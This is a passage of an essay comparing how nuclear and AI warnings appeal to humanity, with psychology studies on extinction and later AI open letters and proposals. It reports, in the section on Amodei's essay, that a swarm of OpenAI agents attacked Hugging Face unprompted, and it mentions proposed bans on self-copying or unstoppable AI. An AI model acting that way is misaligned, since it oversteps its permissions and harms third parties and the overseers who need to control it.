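Both warnings depend on readers thinking that human extinction is terrible. Most people do, but they don't necessarily think it is uniquely bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's thought experiment to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those participants then had to say whether the gap was larger between no catastrophe and a catastrophe that kills 80%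 of people, or between that catastrophe and extinction. Choosing the second gap, as Parfit did, means treating extinction as uniquely bad.

The researchers also varied the description. The table gives the percentage who chose the second gap.

| What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| They kill 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
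| They leave 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| They kill people, and a note points out that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| They kill people, but any survivors' descendants will live in a far better world | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims. When 80% of the population dies, most of the suffering and death has already happened, so the deaths of the last 20% seem to add less. People who read about zebras or infertility focused less on the dying and could think more about the end of the species, although the infertility difference in the American sample might be due to chance. Telling people about the future changed more minds, especially if that future was good.

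The 1955 signers made much the same comparison nearly three decades before Parfit published his, when they called the loss of three great cities minor beside the end of mankind. They closed with the promise of a better future. Judging by Schubert and colleagues' last two rows, this ending probably helped readers see why extinction would be worse than even a very destructive war. The 2023 signers said nothing about the future, so their readers had to imagine it themselves.

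Schubert and colleagues measured people's judgements, not their actions. They did find that 24 of 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause thought extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. The belief may have drawn them to the cause, or they may have learned the argument after joining it.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such judgements affect priorities. When they asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", 63% agreed. But when another 251 ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Its rank varied more from person to person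 than any other issue's. Majority agreement with the 2023 sentence may therefore be weak evidence of how people want governments to spend money.

Participants ranked extinction low even though they thought it possible. Americans gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century, and Chinese respondents gave 15%. When asked how high the chance would have to be for extinction to become the top priority, Americans gave a median of 30% and Chinese respondents gave 40%.

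Coleman and colleagues then tried two ways of changing people's priorities. Some participants first considered a danger to a city of a million people, which made the whole world's population seem larger by comparison. This lowered the chance they required from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more weight against other issues. Others took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on the expected-loss reasoning that Bostrom used to rank extinction first. The lesson didn't change their priorities either, and their median estimate of the risk was lower than that of people who hadn't taken it (5% against 12%).

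This is discouraging for the risk-prioritization framing, at least as a way of reaching the public, because people may accept every number in the argument and still not draw its conclusion. But Coleman and colleagues offered domestic problems as the alternatives, so their results don't show how people would rank AI against pandemics and nuclear war.

### Why large numbers may leave people cold

The American psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term *psychic numbing* for the way concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims. He took it from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had used it for the shutting down of feeling among survivors of the Hiroshima bombing. In one experiment, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to judge a plan that would save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to a refugee camp. People valued the same plan more when the camp held 11,000 refugees than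 when it held 250,000.

In another study, published in 2007, Slovic, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein let people who had just earned five dollars give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of the girl's story. A larger replication in 2023 found no difference between the girl's story and the statistics, which makes the original result less secure.

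The manifesto's signers thought the word "mankind" left people unable to imagine the danger reaching them at all. This is a slightly different problem from the one in Slovic's studies, where subjects responded too weakly to numbers they understood. But the signers' remedy, mentioning readers' own children and grandchildren, is the one Slovic's early work supports. They could have gone further by naming the *Lucky Dragon* crewman who had died, though the failed replication makes it uncertain how much a name would have added.

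Slovic himself argued in 2007 that since we can't rely on feelings to respond to mass killing, we need moral argument, laws and institutions that don't depend on them. The 2023 sentence fits this advice better than the manifesto does, because a ministry can put a danger on its agenda even if nobody there is moved by it. But in a democracy voters influence the agenda, and Coleman and colleagues found voters' priorities hard to change by argument.

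### Does a frightening message need to say what to do?

In a 1965 study by Howard Leventhal and colleagues, Yale students read booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also received a map showing the university health centre and a request to plan when they would go. About 28% of these students got vaccinated, compared with 3% of the others. The more frightening booklets produced no more vaccinations than the milder ones.

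Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, later explained such results with a theory that people first judge whether a danger is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it is, they consider whether there is an effective remedy that they can carry out. If they think there is, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

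Reviews that combine many experiments have found that advice on what to do makes warnings more effective, but they differ on whether warnings work without it. In 2000 Witte and Mike Allen combined about a hundred studies and concluded that strong warnings worked best with strong assurances that people could do something, and produced the most defensive reactions without them. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied both the threat and the advice and recorded what people did. Only six qualified, and in those a threat changed behaviour only when people also believed they could act. Two years later Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers and found that warnings had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Advice increased the effect, but warnings without it still had some, and they found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired.

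Part of the disagreement may come from what the reviewers counted. Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, and opinions are easier to change than habits. If so, a warning without advice may make people worry or agree without making them act. Nearly all of this research concerns health, where a frightened person can stop smoking or get vaccinated. Nobody can renounce nuclear war or make AI safe on their own, so a reader of either warning also has to believe that other people will act.

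The manifesto is much more frightening than the AI statement. Its signers ask the public to endorse a resolution, but many readers might think their remedy, abolishing war, is impossible. According to Witte's theory, those readers would be tempted to stop thinking about the bomb.

The 2023 statement was less likely to cause that reaction, because its sentence is calm apart from the word "extinction", and "mitigating" implies that the risk can be reduced. But the sentence gives an alarmed reader nothing to do, which is roughly Cristianini's complaint. That objection is fairer to the sentence as a message to the public than as one among experts, who could respond by adding their names.

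A warning needs to tell people that a risk can be reduced and that they can help reduce it. Most people already accept the first part. In Coleman and colleagues' American surveys, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated governments' ability to reduce it at 5.8 and companies' at 4.9, but a typical citizen's at only 3.0. People lack a reason to think that they can influence governments and companies, and neither warning gives them one.

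## Which of the two appeals did later nuclear and AI warnings use?

Campaigners against nuclear weapons were still repeating the manifesto's closing words forty years later. People who warn about AI have mostly used neither appeal. Since 2023 they have largely stopped ranking AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and some of their best-known texts don't mention extinction. They have also become much more willing to say who should act.

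### "A loyalty to mankind"

Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash and called his lecture "Remember Your Humanity". In the opening sentence of his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) said that he wanted to speak "as a scientist, but also as a human being". The signers of the 1955 manifesto had moved between these two roles without telling readers which one they were in.

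Rotblat went further than the manifesto. In a passage quoted in Humanists UK's *Joseph Rotblat's glasses*, he told his fellow scientists that safeguarding humankind would require a new loyalty, "a loyalty to mankind", and that "We have to become world citizens." Russell had asked radio listeners to put their loyalties aside while they judged one danger, but Rotblat wanted people to gain an extra loyalty and keep it. He spoke of nurturing a feeling of belonging to the human race, which sounds like it would take years, not one speech. That is probably realistic, since Sparkman and colleagues got only a small change in this feeling from a few minutes of writing.

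Pomper (2005), in *In Memoriam*, reports that Rotblat ended the lecture with "Above all, remember your humanity." This is milder than "forget the rest" because it lets people keep their other commitments as long as humanity comes first. Hook would still have objected, but a patriot or a socialist could accept Rotblat's version more easily.

Rotblat also held ordinary people partly responsible. In 2002 he called nuclear deterrence morally unacceptable and wrote that by acquiescing in it "not only the leaders but each of us" was gambling with the survival of civilization. The manifesto's signers had asked the public only to endorse a resolution. If Rotblat was right, every citizen of a nuclear power was already doing something wrong and could stop, though he would have needed to explain how. Hook would have added that giving up deterrence is also a gamble.

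### From the species to the victims

In the 2010s the Red Cross, disarmament groups and governments without nuclear weapons took a different approach. Their campaign, known as the humanitarian initiative, urged states to judge nuclear weapons by what they do to people. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on these effects in 2013 and 2014. In July 2017, 122 governments voted at the United Nations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose members may not make, own, use or threaten to use them. No country with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations.

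Campaigners for the treaty argued that one nuclear explosion over a city would injure far more people than doctors and aid agencies could treat, and that the harm would cross borders. They concluded that no government could justify using the weapons for any reason, and that states should ban them as they had banned chemical and biological weapons. The treaty's preamble mentions human survival, but the argument does not depend on it. The manifesto's signers had called the loss of London, New York and Moscow minor compared with the end of mankind, but the treaty's supporters thought the destruction of a single city was reason enough for a ban.

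This approach avoids some of the manifesto's difficulties. The signers of 1955 worried that "mankind" was too abstract to move anyone, whereas the treaty's supporters could point to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and to people harmed by nuclear tests. Critics had also complained that talk of one humanity hides unequal responsibility. The treaty assigns responsibility by requiring members that have used or tested nuclear weapons to help the countries they harmed. This rule has had little effect so far because no country that has tested nuclear weapons has joined.

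Russell might have found the remedy disappointing. The treaty bans nuclear weapons but not war, and the 1955 signers accepted such a ban "only as a first step". But the campaign resembles the plan in his 1954 broadcast, which relied on neutral countries. He wanted them only to report on the danger, whereas in 2017 countries without the weapons wrote the treaty themselves and hoped that others would eventually follow it.

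### Why the list of dangers disappeared

In September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. "Red lines" are prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations signed, including Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warned that AI could "escalate risks such as engineered pandemics", and included disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations in the same list. It thus presented pandemics as something AI might cause, whereas the 2023 "global priority" statement had presented them as a danger comparable to AI. The organisers of the call treated nuclear war in a similar way. One of their examples of a possible red line is a ban on letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons,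 a decision the United States and China have already agreed should stay with humans.

This wording avoids a common objection in Rethink Priorities' survey, that AI is not as bad as nuclear war, because readers can agree without comparing the two that a computer should not launch missiles. It also avoids the double counting that troubled the official in the worked example. But it lacks the shorthand that made the 2023 sentence so easy to report, because a list of six harms doesn't show which is worst.

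The call also does not mention extinction. Stuart Russell came closest in a comment published beside it, writing that powerful AI could be the most significant event in human history and that world powers must ensure "it is not the last". Readers who know the debate will recognize the allusion to extinction. Because the call itself leaves it out, diplomats can quote the call without having to defend a claim about human extinction.

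A month later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of March 2023, published a 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The organisers' introductory paragraph, reproduced in a forum copy, lists the dangers, beginning with economic obsolescence and loss of freedom and ending with "even potential human extinction". Extinction also comes last in the institute's accompanying press release, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

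That order matches Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, in which messages about jobs did best and those about existential risk did worst. The organisers can't have been following those results, because the survey ended the day before the statement came out. They may have reached the same judgement independently, or listed the harms from the most familiar to the least.

The tendency to leave extinction out continued in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, if that ever became necessary. They warned that AI's capabilities may soon grow too fast for people to understand or control the systems they build, but did not say what would follow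 from losing control.

Mowshowitz reprinted the letter and praised it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He thought that leaving out the full scope of the danger was one of the organisers' key decisions, because people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". Hendrycks had given nearly the same reason in 2023 for leaving policies out of a statement that used the word "extinction". The 2026 letter included a policy but not that word. Russell included both, and eleven people signed.

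Nate Soares thought the employees had conceded too much to get signatures. The 2026 letter opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers promising better commutes when they introduce a bridge that might collapse. He also noticed that the public may take "emerging risks" to mean AI models that break into other companies' computers, while many signers are thinking of machines that displace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but considered it the right choice. If Soares is right about the signers, the organisers gave up some of the common knowledge that the 2023 statement had created, because a signature on the 2026 letter doesn't show whether the signer fears extinction.

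### Who should act?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on red lines "by the end of 2026" and to enforce them. The organisers explain in their press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) that separate national rules can't manage "a borderless technology". On their website, they suggest dividing the work between an international treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and a technical body modelled on the IAEA. These proposals are much more detailed than anything in the 2023 sentence. The deadline is less firm than it looks, because the organisers' timetable says only that by the end of 2026 governments could propose a resolution at the United Nations or announce the start of negotiations.

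They cite the 2017 nuclear treaty as proof that "determined coalitions of middle powers and civil society" can make binding law without the strongest military powers. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because that treaty has not yet removed any warheads. An AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies that build the most powerful systems, though its members could refuse to buy from them, a kind of pressure that was never possible with nuclear weapons.

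"Pacing the Frontier" names only one government, the United States. Its signers ask it to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. They say every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The situation resembles Russell's duel, but the employees appealed to one of the duellists instead of a neutral friend. That makes sense because the largest AI companies are American, but it gives Beijing a reason to distrust the United States as a go-between. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed, thought the effort would need only the United States and China to begin with.

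It is unclear how well the letter represents AI workers. According to a count Mowshowitz reprinted, which used LinkedIn figures for company size, the signers made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of Google's. Many held senior posts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. This is strong evidence of concern among senior people, but not much evidence of what the thousands who didn't sign think, since some of them may never have seen it.

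Six weeks later one of the executives who had signed in 2023 put his own company on the list of actors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also signed the employees' letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

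- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside inspectors the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* adds that governments may have to exempt them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
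- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the danger that the other side will cheat in secret.

For at least one company, the steps answer the complaint that executives gave up nothing when they signed the 2023 sentence. Amodei published a sequel on 30 November. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic said it had in the meantime delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 employees to safety work, and introduced a trial 14-day wait before a new model may help develop the next one. Outsiders will need the embedded evaluators to confirm this. The old suspicion also persists. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto mentions a reading of the September essay as a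 marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market launch, though he took Amodei at his word.

The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also contains the clearest statement of responsibility in any of these texts. Amodei wrote that the size of the risks depends largely on what AI's builders, and the societies that regulate them, choose to do. He rejected the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Griffin had complained in 2023 that the comparison with pandemics made AI look like a natural hazard, and here Amodei concedes the point. Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks very small.

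The *Statement on Superintelligence* is the exception to this trend. Its signers call for a prohibition without saying who should impose it. Only governments could impose one, so the omission matters less than it did in 2023, but it is still unclear whether the signers want national laws or a treaty.

### Prepare, slow down or stop?

The employees made the smallest request, for tools that would allow a slowdown later. Ball said he did not know whether anyone would ever need them, but that having no plan would be negligent. The employees' request is similar in spirit to the manifesto's first, which was for scientists to meet and assess the danger.

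The red lines campaign calls for prohibitions on AI, but its organisers say that scientists and diplomats must settle the details. Its website gives examples, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody could shut down after losing control of them. People can therefore agree that there should be lines while disagreeing about where to draw them. Hendrycks got round disagreement in a similar way in 2023, by leaving out the remedy altogether.

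Amodei wanted companies to slow down at once, but not to stop. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, though his argument depends on researchers using that time well. Supporters of the 2023 pause could reply that governments might have used it to build the inspection system he now wants.

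The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this was a global ban and not another temporary pause. The second condition is new because it lets the public keep the ban in place by withholding support, whereas in 1955 people could subscribe to a resolution. The signers do not say which public they mean or how anyone would measure its support. If one country's approval were enough to end the ban, people in other countries would be exposed to a danger they had not agreed to, as the fishermen of the *Lucky Dragon* were.

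US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote on the day Amodei's sequel appeared. Amodei had asked for laws too, including mandatory risk assessments, independent tests that could block a model, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could be used to help build a more advanced one. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

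Casar and Amodei disagree mainly about two questions that nobody can yet answer. One is whether more research can make systems far smarter than people controllable. If it can't, a slower pace only delays the disaster. The other is whether China's government would keep to a ban. Amodei thinks that if it broke the ban, stopping would hand the technology to the people he trusts least.

### Does any AI warning appeal to the species?

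The language closest to the manifesto's is in an earlier essay by Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He recalled a film in which an astronomer would like to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence, then wrote that AI "will test who we are as a species". Amodei was describing a test that the species faces, whereas Russell wanted readers to make a judgement as members of a species instead of as Communists or anti-Communists.

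Amodei doesn't ask his readers for that. His plan divides governments into democratic and authoritarian, and in November he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He could argue, much as Hook would have, that a tyranny armed with the most powerful AI would itself be a disaster for humanity. His approach quickly met opposition. Alberto recounts that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, while President Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Russell had promised to use no word that would appeal to one group over another to avoid this kind of answer. His neutral wording didn't win over everybody either, as Siegbahn's refusal shows.

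The red lines campaign comes closer to his method in its choice of signers. They include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Their governments disagree about whether Taiwan is a country. But the organisers say little about shared humanity. They call cooperation "the most rational form of national self-interest", and the signers of 1955 also appealed to national self-interest in their resolution.

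Some signers went further in their comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared a race in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together", which is a good summary of the manifesto's case against seeking victory. Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the UN General Assembly, wrote that humanity "has never met intelligence higher than ours". His appeal gives humanity an outsider, which Russell's did not. Jackson and colleagues' experiments suggest that thinking about robots can make human differences seem smaller, though nobody has tested whether a remark like Kőrösi's has that effect. Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, asked for unity "both from human and from AI", including machines rather than treating them as outsiders.

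Religious writers have a longer practice of addressing all of humanity. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence, which grounds a person's worth in a dignity given by God and not in what that person can do. Though this may not have been its main purpose, the argument avoids a weakness in Russell's radio defence of the species, which rested partly on human achievements in science and art and would look weaker if machines did both better. The note also discusses some researchers' fear that AI weapons could threaten the survival of humanity, and repeats a 1965 church council's call to consider war with an entirely new attitude. That call closely resembles the manifesto's "think in a new way", though the council could have reached it without reading Russell.

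Russell's appeal named the quarrel, asked both sides to suspend it, and told them that neither could win. None of the AI texts does all three. The third may be the obstacle, since the rival developers believe there is a great deal to win.

| Text | Addresses people as one species? | Ranks the danger? | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat's Nobel lecture (1995) | Yes, through "a loyalty to mankind" | Ranks loyalties, with humanity "above all" | Scientists, and everyone as "world citizens" | Take responsibility for humanity's survival |
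| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Partly, but argues mainly from harm to victims | No | States that join | Ban nuclear weapons and help people they have harmed |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (September 2025) | Only in some signers' comments | No, pandemics are a risk AI could worsen | Governments | Agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026 |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | No, but contrasts AI with "all humans" | No, extinction comes last among AI's harms | Not named | Prohibit superintelligence until science and the public agree |
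| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | No | No | The US government | Support an international effort to build tools for a slowdown |
| Amodei's essay (September 2026) | No, separates democratic from authoritarian states | Lists loss of control, misuse and economic disruption together | AI companies, then democratic governments, then all governments | Slow the growth of AI's capabilities and let outsiders check |
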